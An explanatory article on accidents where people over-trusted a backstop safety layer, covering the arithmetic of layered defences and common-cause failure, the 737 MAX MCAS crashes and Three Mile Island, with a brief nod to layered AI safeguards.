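# Disasters in which a backstop safety layer was wrongly assumed to cover a risk

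## What is a backstop, and when does relying on one give false assurance?

A backstop is a safeguard that people rely on when earlier safeguards have failed. For example, if someone leaves a pan on the stove and it starts a fire, a smoke alarm wakes people so they can get out of the house. Nuclear plants, oil rigs, aircraft and spacecraft also have backstops. In several well-known disasters, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and Challenger, the people in charge had counted on a backstop that did not stop the accident. Developers of AI systems now also rely on backstops, such as automated filters and human reviewers.

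Smoke alarms save lives. In home fires reported to US fire departments between 2012 and 2016, 5.7 people died per 1,000 fires where an alarm operated, compared with 12.3 per 1,000 where the home had no alarm or the alarm failed (Ahrens, 2019, *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*). The gap is large, although some of it may exist because monitored alarm systems call the fire service to small fires that nobody would otherwise report.

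An installed smoke alarm may not work, though. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) questioned 1,060 households and tested the alarms in 985 of them. It estimates that 99% of US households have a smoke alarm but 16% have no working alarm for either smoke or carbon monoxide, nearly always because the alarms are dead rather than missing. Of the households that expected every alarm to work, 16% had at least one faulty alarm. A third of households never test their smoke alarms, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). A household whose alarm is dead is as exposed as one without an alarm, and has less apparent reason to act.

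### Terms

A safety layer is any device, procedure, program or person whose job is to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Norway's offshore regulator similarly counts "technical, operational and/or organizational elements" as barriers, so a maintenance routine or a trained crew qualifies, as does a valve. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) quotes this definition with approval. A backstop is a later layer that people rely on when earlier ones fail.

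Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, such as two alarms in one hallway. Defence in depth means using several layers, usually with different jobs, so that no single failure causes an accident. In a house, the layers against fire might be care at the stove, an alarm, a closed bedroom door and the fire brigade. Layers are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Components can be redundant without being independent, as when two mains-powered alarms without batteries share a circuit and a tripped breaker disables both.

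False assurance is confidence in a safety layer that exceeds what the layer can do in the situation that arises. A layer can therefore pass every test and still give false assurance. For example, Ahrens cites a finding that a closed lightweight door cuts the sound of an alarm in another room by 10 to 20 decibels, which may be enough for a heavy sleeper to sleep through it. A poor layer gives no false assurance if everybody knows it is poor.

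The nuclear industry has worked out defence in depth more fully than most industries have. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels. Conservative design prevents abnormal operation; control and protection systems catch departures from normal operation; engineered safety features handle the accidents the designers planned for; accident management deals with more severe ones; and off-site emergency response limits the harm from a release of radioactive material. The group calls the independence of the levels a key element. It also says that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant with one of them missing.

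A group at the US nuclear regulator studying the lessons of the Fukushima accident found that defence in depth has no rigid definition because it is a philosophy, Nuclear Engineering International reports. An operator who claims to have it therefore tells us little without naming the layers and the events each one covers.

The best-known model of layered safety is the Swiss cheese model. The psychologist James Reason developed it over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020). In the version Reason presented to doctors in *Human error* (2000), each layer of defence is a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A single hole usually does no damage, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them. Reason traces the holes to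 active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and to latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures have built in and that may go unnoticed for years. The model helps investigators decide where to look, but it provides no way to calculate how often the holes line up, and readers can easily come away thinking that this happens by chance.

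### The arithmetic of layers

The argument for stacking safety layers is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose that a first layer misses 1 dangerous case in 10 and that a second layer behind it also misses 1 in 10. Out of 1,000 dangerous cases, 100 get past the first layer and 10 of those get past the second, so together the layers miss 1 in 100. Engineers call each layer's 1 in 10 its probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when it is needed.

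Adding safety layers reduces risk quickly if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each of which fails 1 time in 10, and assume that harm requires all ten to fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, and nine of the ten add no protection.

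Everything therefore hangs on independence. Written out in full, the rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

The second factor is the backstop's miss rate on the cases that got past the first layer. This can be much higher than its average miss rate over all cases, because whatever made a case hard for the first layer may also make it hard for the backstop. The backstop also tends to work in worse conditions. The IAEA group puts prevention ahead of mitigation partly because a plant's performance generally deteriorates once the plant has left its normal state, which makes measures that act late less predictable.

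Process engineers formalize the calculation as layers of protection analysis, which combines the frequency of the event that starts an accident with the failure probability of each layer. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a layer counts only if it is independent of the starting event and of the other layers, it prevents the harm when it works as designed, and its performance can be audited. Training and written procedures are useful but may not qualify, because a lapse in them may itself start the accident.

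A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more layers from one shared cause. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, adds that the failures must happen close enough together to put the system's task in doubt. Two alarms that fail in different years, with a repair in between, do not count. The shared cause can also start the accident. For example, a power cut can lead a household to light candles and also disable a mains-powered alarm that has no battery. The IAEA group worries about fire, flood and earthquake at nuclear plants because each can both cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it. Bad calibration or poor maintenance can also be the shared cause.

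The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta factor. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its twin; the remaining share, 1 − β, comes from the component's own random faults. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes the method as an approximation, and it is a crude one, but it shows what matters. For two layers with the same miss rate p:

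P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p = 0.1 as before and a fifth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.2), the probability that both layers fail is 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 0.026. That is more than two and a half times the 0.01 that plain multiplication gives, and about three quarters of it comes from the shared cause.

A third layer of the same kind, exposed to the same shared cause, helps little. It lowers the joint miss rate to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205, whereas multiplying the three miss rates as if the layers were independent would give 0.001. Adding more such layers can never bring the joint rate below βp, here 0.02. At that point, designers gain more by reducing β, through different technologies, separate power supplies or physical distance, than by adding another copy.

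Zio (2025) argues in a lecture on reliability that an analyst who ignores dependent failures will grossly underestimate the risk, which follows directly from the arithmetic. Zio's broader claim, that modern technological systems are all highly redundant and still fail because of dependent failures, is too sweeping, since some systems do fail at a single unprotected point. The nuclear industry has not yet solved the problem. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) describes the ideal as "consecutive and independent levels of protection", but notes that practice still needs strengthening at every level and lists adequate independence as the first remedy.

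### When an added layer makes matters worse

In all of these examples, the imperfect backstop is still better than none, since 0.026 is well below 0.1. An added layer can do net harm only if the existing layer gets weaker.

Let p be the first layer's miss rate before the addition and p′ its miss rate afterwards. Let q′ be the backstop's real miss rate on the cases that reach it. Before the addition, a fraction p of dangerous cases ends in an accident. Afterwards the fraction is p′q′. Risk rises only if

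p′q′ > p

Suppose the first layer misses 1 case in 10 (p = 0.1). The designers add a backstop, assume it misses 1 in 10 of the cases that reach it, and conclude that the whole system now misses 1 in 100 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But the people who run the first layer become less careful, and it starts to miss 3 cases in 10 (p′ = 0.3), while the backstop misses half of the cases that reach it (q′ = 0.5). The system therefore misses 15 cases in 100 (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), which is fifteen times what the designers believe and 50% more than before they added the backstop.

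Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives plausible reasons for the first layer to become less reliable. Two come from an article by Scott Sagan on security forces at nuclear sites. One is shirking, where a person who knows that others have checked something, and that more will check it later, checks it less carefully. The other is overcompensation. For example, operators given a second limit detector on a machine let it run past the first limit because they expect the second detector to catch any problem. Norman adds that dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of the job, for instance by propping open a locked door. His examples show that p′ can exceed p, but he doesn't measure by how much.

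How much the first layer slackens matters, because a good backstop can offset a lot of slackening before the inequality holds and the risk rises. Even a useless backstop, with q′ = 1, leaves the risk unchanged if the first layer stays as good as before. With q′ = 0.5, the first layer's miss rate has to more than double for the risk to rise. With q′ = 0.1, it has to grow more than tenfold, which is impossible if it starts at 0.1.

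A middle case is probably more common. If p′ = 0.15 and q′ = 0.3, the combined miss rate is 0.045. The system is safer than it was with one layer, so the backstop is worth keeping. But the system is four and a half times as dangerous as its designers think, and they may act on that false assurance. The inequality assumes that the number of dangerous cases stays the same, but a firm that believes its miss rate is 0.01 may well decide to accept more of them. If it takes on three times as many, it will have 0.135 accidents for every dangerous case it used to face, compared with 0.1 before it had a backstop. The inequality also leaves out any accidents that the backstop itself causes, for example by acting when it should not.

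### Five questions

A miss rate can't be measured from a single disaster, but five simpler questions address most of the same issues. Questions 1 to 4 are about q′, the backstop's real performance, and question 5 is about p′.

1. Did the backstop's design cover this event? The design basis is the set of accidents that a system's designers built its safeguards to handle, and the IAEA group concedes that nothing can guarantee against worse. A smoke alarm in the hallway has a design basis too. In tests that Ahrens describes, so little smoke escaped from a closed room that alarms in the hallway and the adjacent rooms detected none.

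2. Was it in working order? A standby device can have a dormant failure, a fault that stays hidden until somebody tests the device or needs it. When fire officers in Dallas went back to homes where they had installed alarms with long-life batteries about ten years earlier, 22% of the alarms still worked. Across the country, the commonest reason for an alarm to stay silent in a fire was a missing or disconnected battery, and people often disable alarms because cooking keeps setting them off.

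3. Could the same cause that defeated the earlier layers disable it? This covers shared damage and shared supplies such as power, but also shared mistakes, as when one technician services both devices in the same wrong way.

4. Did whoever had to act have the information and the time? Many backstops end in a person. McLeod (2016), in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies*, calls human performance the single most widely relied-on barrier in the process industries, both as a control in its own right and as the means of maintaining the engineered ones. Of the people who died in US home fires between 2018 and 2022 despite a working alarm, 28% died in fires where the alarm failed to alert the occupants and 9% where it alerted them and they failed to respond, according to Chatham County's *Fall back, spring into fire safety*.

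5. Did trust in it weaken other precautions? This is the hardest to answer, because it requires knowing what people would have done without the backstop. The smoke alarm figures do not settle it even for smoke alarms. They show that many households are wrong about their alarms, and nothing about whether those households are more careless with the stove.

Offshore engineers in Britain already work with a similar list. Energy Institute guidance, reproduced by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, asks operators to specify what a safety-critical element must do, how long it must perform, how likely it is to work on demand, what it must survive and which other systems it depends on. That covers questions 1 to 3 well. British rules treat human actions separately, as safety-critical tasks, which partly covers question 4. Nothing on the list covers question 5. An element could fully meet its performance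 standard while the crew, knowing that it does, takes less care over everything else.

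## Why did Boeing count on pilots to stop a faulty system on the 737 MAX?

Boeing relied on the crew as the backstop for software on the 737 MAX that could push the nose down on its own. It expected the pilots to notice and stop the software at once if it acted by mistake. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, the software acted on a false reading from one sensor, and the pilots did not stop it in time.

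### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing found early in the design that they tended to lift the nose further when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered the engines' effect by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

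*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US air accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version of MCAS worked. The system activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if they did so and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again after 5 seconds.

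This is sensible if the sensor works, because the nose comes down, the angle of attack falls, and MCAS returns the stabilizer to where it was. If the sensor is stuck on a high value, the reading never falls, and MCAS pushes the nose down again after every correction for as long as the crew flies by hand with the flaps up.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one. The sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. The report also notes that MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker uses two sensors.

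### How an assumption about pilots lowered the design requirements

Before a new airliner can fly passengers, its maker has to work out how bad each possible failure would be. Engineers call this a functional hazard assessment. They class each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. They expect a catastrophic failure to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The class determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment and for the crew's procedures and training.

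Boeing did consider the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not, up to the full movement it could command. It classed this as "major" in normal flight, meaning that the failure should be remote and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Boeing told the NTSB that it had used four assumptions about pilots:

- Pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could override it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
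- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to relieve any extra force on the control column, for instance by re-trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

Boeing made these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing also expected an MCAS fault to look like a runaway stabilizer, a failure that pilots train for, in which the electric motor drives the stabilizer towards one end of its travel. Pilots respond by setting two cutout switches, which disconnect the motor, and then trimming the aircraft with a hand wheel. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognize a runaway and complete this procedure within 4 seconds. A panel of international regulators that reviewed the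 MAX's certification found no studies supporting the guidance on reaction times, the House committee reports. The panel added that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer.

The severity rating therefore depended on how pilots were expected to perform, and it determined how much other protection the design needed. The committee quotes FAA guidance, written for smaller aircraft, that the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophic failure. According to the committee, Boeing did not rate an MCAS fault as hazardous enough to require redundant features such as multiple sensors. The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash similarly concluded, in a passage quoted by AirInsight, that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

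So trust in the backstop did weaken an earlier layer here, before any airline pilot had flown the aircraft and without anyone on the flight deck becoming careless. In the earlier arithmetic, Boeing accepted a higher miss rate in the first layer (p) because it assumed the crew's miss rate (q′) was close to zero.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing checked its assumptions with pilots in an engineering flight simulator. The testers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and felt the control column grow heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

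The cause mattered, though, because a false angle-of-attack reading sets off more than MCAS. On the flights where this fault later occurred, it also triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing did not simulate these alerts, and the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include them. Each alert has its own procedure. The one for the stick shaker includes easing the nose down, which is the opposite of what a pilot needs to do when MCAS has already pushed it down.

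One broken sensor could therefore start the emergency and slow the crew's response to it. This is a common-cause failure, affecting both the machine and the people meant to back it up. The tests could not reveal it because they exposed the pilots to the stabilizer movement without the noise and confusion that would come with it.

In March 2016, well into the programme, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing then reconsidered the hazard. The NTSB records that pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator and that the hazard classification stayed the same. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments on the updated logic. Both accounts could be true if the pilots' evaluation was Boeing's only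 reassessment.

### What people at Boeing knew

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would react slowly. In an email of 1 November 2012, obtained by the House committee, an engineer described a simulator trial of a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, which the pilot progressively tightens. One Boeing pilot, working closely with a colleague, reacted in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing could rely on training to make pilots quick enough and class the failure as hazardous, or should assume that some would recognize it too slowly and raise it to the more severe catastrophic class.

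Six internal Boeing documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018 repeated the finding that a reaction slower than 10 seconds would be catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. At least four of the people who prepared, approved or received these documents were authorized representatives, Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of sharing the documents. Aviation Week quotes the committee's explanation that the representatives had no specific requirement to tell the FAA.

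The committee often uses harsh language, but on these points it relies on Boeing's own documents. The trial is weaker evidence than the word "catastrophic" suggests. It involved one slow pilot in a demanding turn, and Boeing's documents rated the failure in that manoeuvre as hazardous even when the pilot reacted in about 4 seconds. The trial also did not measure how fast crews would react just after take-off. Still, the reaction times of two of Boeing's own pilots had differed by more than 6 seconds on the same failure, so 4 seconds was not a safe upper limit for airline crews.

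In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was an authorized representative asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS or whether "some checking" took place. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim in a low-speed manoeuvre, and an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading were wrong. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting a week later discussed a sensor stuck on a high value. They concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting, that MCAS was small in comparison, and that Boeing did not need to redesign it.

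That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the simulator tests. The group knew that the same fault would set off the stick shaker, and they treated this as a reason to worry less about MCAS. Boeing later told the committee that the group had expected crews to manage repeated activations with well-understood piloting techniques. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, knew less than the people at the meeting. He told committee staff that when he approved MCAS, he didn't know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow reaction by pilots could be catastrophic.

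Boeing relied on flight crews to stop MCAS if it malfunctioned, but most airline pilots had never heard of the system. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA for permission to delete references to it from the pilots' operating manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot assured an FAA official that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed to the deletion.

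### Three crews, one fault

Three crews faced a false sensor reading with MCAS active. The table draws on the accounts of the NTSB and the House committee.

| | Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading above the right's | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| On the flight deck | two pilots and an off-duty pilot | two pilots | two pilots |
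| MCAS activations | several | more than 20 | four |
| Cutout switches | used, and left in cutout until landing | not used | used, then apparently switched back |
| Outcome | landed safely | 189 dead | 157 dead |

On the flight from Denpasar, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued until landing. MCAS activated several times, and the crew trimmed against it each time, before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. According to the House committee, an off-duty pilot in the spare seat recognized the problem and told them what to do. The captain set the trim switches to cutout, moved them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, and set them to cutout again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

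The next morning another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. Both pilots had thousands of hours on 737s. They began the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds but did not identify a runaway stabilizer. At one point they extended the flaps for almost 2 minutes, which disables MCAS. After they retracted them, MCAS acted more than 20 times in about 6 minutes. The crew trimmed against every input, so this was not automation bias. They did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the aircraft dived. They had little margin for a lapse, as Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

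The crew of Ethiopian 302 did use the cutout switches. According to the BEA, the French air accident investigator, which took part in the inquiry, MCAS first moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units of trim to 2.1, and the captain trimmed back for only 2 seconds, too little to change much. MCAS then acted again, and the captain trimmed for 9 seconds, which cancelled the second movement but not the first. The crew set the switches to cutout with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, while the captain was pulling on the column with a force of 80 pounds.

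Cutting out the motor stops MCAS, but it also disconnects the pilots' electric trim. The crew then have to turn a hand wheel to move the stabilizer, which gets harder as the aircraft flies faster because the air pushes harder against the stabilizer. Flight 302 was by now exceeding its maximum speed of 340 knots. The wheel was hard to turn, Aviation Week reports, and the crew switched the motor back on to try to raise the nose. The flight recorder shows two short nose-up inputs about 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down again.

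The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. Even the crew who landed safely needed several activations of the system, an extra pilot and some trial and error to do what Boeing had expected any two trained pilots to do immediately. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that nobody could count on pilots to respond promptly and correctly.

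### How the first recovery hid the hazard

After landing in Jakarta, the captain of the Denpasar flight reported the airspeed and altitude messages and a warning light about differing pressures in the control system. He did not report the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the use of the cutout switches. The maintenance log therefore described faulty instruments but left out that the aircraft's nose had repeatedly been forced down and that the crew had saved the aircraft by disabling part of the flight controls.

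Others could have caught the omission. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the crew filed a separate post-flight report outside office hours, but it also lacked the proper details and nobody processed it until the next day. The Indonesian investigators said the incomplete report had become a hazard. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that they also faulted Lion Air's maintenance staff for not grounding the aircraft and found strong indications that the staff had not tested the second-hand sensor when they installed it.

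When a backstop prevents an accident, the plane lands uneventfully and the only trace of the problem is what someone writes down. The crew of flight 610 took over an aircraft with a faulty sensor, without the information that would have helped them most. Lion Air also lost its chance to ground the aircraft, and Boeing and the FAA lost theirs to learn about the fault before it killed anyone.

Even after the crash of flight 610 exposed the hazard, the pilots remained the backstop. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the switches in cutout. The directive did not name MCAS. Aviation Week reports that Boeing and the FAA had concluded that the software needed changing, but that the risk did not justify doing more in the meantime. The Columbian's *Independent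 report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the FAA's formal analysis behind this decision, from December 2018. A National Academies panel later reviewed the FAA's methods at the request of Congress and called for substantial improvements. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel.

In January 2019 an FAA office began to review MCAS. According to the House committee, the office's draft report implied that the assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty. Senior managers were still reading the draft when Ethiopian 302 crashed.

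### Should the crews have coped?

There is a serious case that trained crews should have saved both aircraft. Pilots memorize the runaway stabilizer procedure. The trim switches under the pilot's thumb could reverse MCAS at any time, and the crew from Denpasar showed that an ordinary flight could end safely despite the fault. By March 2019 pilots also had the FAA's directive.

The BEA makes this argument most strongly for Ethiopian 302, and much of its criticism concerns what the crew did before MCAS first acted. When the stick shaker started, the crew should have disconnected the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. They left the autothrottle on, and the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt and, because of false readings from the same faulty sensor, put the aircraft into a descent to gain speed. It disconnected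 after 33 seconds. The engines stayed at take-off thrust until the end of the flight, which explains the excessive speed and much of the force on the controls. The captain also used far too little electric trim to relieve the force on the column, though pilots in later simulator sessions felt it was instinctive to use as much as they needed.

Ethiopia's investigators left all of this out of their findings on the cause. Their final report, from December 2022, lists only the repeated MCAS inputs and the false sensor reading behind them, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The report also omitted the US investigators' comments, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, which it called an unusual step. The BEA followed a week later, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023).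 Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the crash, but says that some people involved in the inquiry think the pilots' performance played an even greater role.

The BEA's account is persuasive and explains much of why flight 302 went so badly, but it does not justify Boeing's assumption. The "major" class was justified only if crews in general, not just good ones, would stop MCAS promptly under the conditions that the fault itself created. A designer who relies on pilots as the last layer of safety has to expect some of them to be inexperienced and frightened. Airlines employ first officers like the one on flight 302, who had about 300 flying hours. The BEA says that he seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, and that the captain's haste to engage the autopilot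 may have been a symptom of stress.

One of the BEA's findings complicates the NTSB's explanation: the crew never mentioned the airspeed and altitude messages, and the BEA thinks they most probably did not see them. If so, the main distractions on flight 302 were the stick shaker and a general caution light, and clearer messages might not have helped much, though better training might have. Ethiopian Airlines had sent out the information about MCAS through an electronic document system that, the BEA says, gave it no way to check whether pilots had read or understood it. The BEA also complained that the final report never analysed why the crew behaved as they did. Without that analysis, nobody can say how much better training would have improved the crew's chances.

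### What has changed in the rules

In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to close the gap in the original tests. Under its proposal, a manufacturer that assumed pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly would have to consider every alert that could accompany the failure. This would apply to the MAX and all other US-certified airliners. The NTSB also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a given design.

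The FAA cleared a modified MAX to fly again in November 2020, with changes to pilot training. The next month, Congress passed a law ordering the agency to review and update its requirements on flight-deck human factors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in effect since 26 September 2024, standardizes how manufacturers assess the safety of airliner systems, including flight controls. An interim FAA policy, published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), provides for checks at several milestones on whether a system that has changed during certification should now count as novel or unusual. Such a check might have caught the expansion of MCAS in 2016. GAMA (2023) made 15 recommendations on pilot response time and other topics, and GAMA's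 *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a December 2024 method for predicting crew errors and a December 2025 method for choosing representative test pilots.

The most direct remedy is a provision of US law, summarized by PolicyRisk, that bars the FAA from approving a new or changed type of airliner unless the maker shows that it used realistic assumptions about how pilots respond when something goes wrong. The assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and must take account of the scientific consensus among human-factors experts on realistic response times. The provision covers aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats and their cargo versions, but it applies only from the day after the FAA issues a separate set of rules that the 2020 law calls for.

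The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no new proposals on pilot response from July to mid-September 2026, although the agency may have acted before July. The FAA published draft guidance on cockpit controls such as touchscreens and switches in August 2026, according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026), but the guidance does not set response times. If the FAA has not yet issued the rules that the law refers to, the requirement for realistic assumptions is still not in force.

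## Why did emergency cooling not save the reactor core at Three Mile Island?

Engineers relied on an emergency cooling system to protect the reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a valve in the plant's second unit stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency system started automatically about two minutes later and worked, but the operators then cut its flow by more than 90% because their instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water. Inspections in the 1980s showed that about half of the core had melted. The containment building, the next layer of protection, kept in most of the dangerous material.

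### How water cools the reactor

In a pressurized-water reactor, uranium fuel heats water that pumps circulate through a closed loop under high pressure, which keeps it from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate supply, the feedwater, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. Shutting down the reactor stops the fission, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. At first this heat is about 6% of what the fission produced, which is enough to wreck the fuel if no water carries it away.

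The pressurizer is a tank connected to the loop, partly full of water, with steam on top that absorbs changes in volume. A relief valve above it opens when the pressure gets too high and should close when the pressure has fallen. If it sticks open, the reactor leaks until the operators shut the block valve, a second valve on the same line. High-pressure injection is the backstop. When pressure in the loop drops sharply, large pumps automatically force in water to replace what is escaping.

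The control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which is a good guide as long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid water.

### The morning of 28 March

The unit was running at 97% power when its feedwater pumps stopped just after 4 a.m. As is normal after such a failure, the reactor water grew hotter and expanded, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down.

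| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | Feedwater stops. The relief valve opens, and 13 seconds into the accident it should close but sticks open |
| 4:02 | High-pressure injection starts automatically, at about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| 4:05 | Operators stop one injection pump and throttle the other, leaving less than 100 gallons a minute |
| 4:06 | Water in the reactor starts to boil |
| 4:11 | An alarm signals high water in the sump of the containment building |
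| 5:14 to 5:41 | Operators shut down the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking because they are pumping steam as well as water |
| 6:15 | The water is below the top of the core |
| 6:22 | Operators close the block valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened |
| About 7:20 | Operators turn injection back up, for 18 minutes |

In the first 100 minutes, the cooling loop lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity, through the relief valve and a drain line that the operators were using to lower the water level. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the injection pumps had been supplying before the operators throttled them. This suggests that full injection could have replaced the lost water, though the comparison is rough because both flows depend on the pressure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island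 (1979) also found that full injection would have prevented the core damage, even with the relief valve stuck open.

The emergency feedwater system also failed in the first minutes. Its pumps started, but a closed valve on each of its two lines kept water from reaching the steam generators. Someone may have left both valves shut after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights, and the operator missed the other. The crew found and opened the valves after 8 minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew while the leak continued.

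### Why the operators cut the flow

The operators saw the pressurizer filling up. They had been trained to keep the reactor from "going solid", which happens when water fills the whole loop and leaves no cushion of steam. A solid system is harder to control and may suffer damage. Edward Frederick, the operator who throttled the pumps, later testified that the rapidly rising level had made him think they were injecting too much water.

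The water level in the pressurizer rose at first because the pumps were adding more water than the valve was letting out. Then the steam generators boiled dry, so the reactor's remaining water got hotter and expanded. From about the sixth minute, water was turning to steam inside the reactor, and the steam pushed liquid up into the pressurizer, which looked full while the core was losing the water that covered it.

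The stuck valve therefore drained the reactor and also helped produce the reading that led the crew to throttle the injection. This was a common-cause failure. Extra injection pumps would not have helped, because the operators would have throttled those as well.

The crew should have been able to recognize the leak from the falling pressure, and they did check the relief valve. But the light on the panel showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had added this light as a remedy only after the relief valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier, and the light then helped to hide the valve's second failure.

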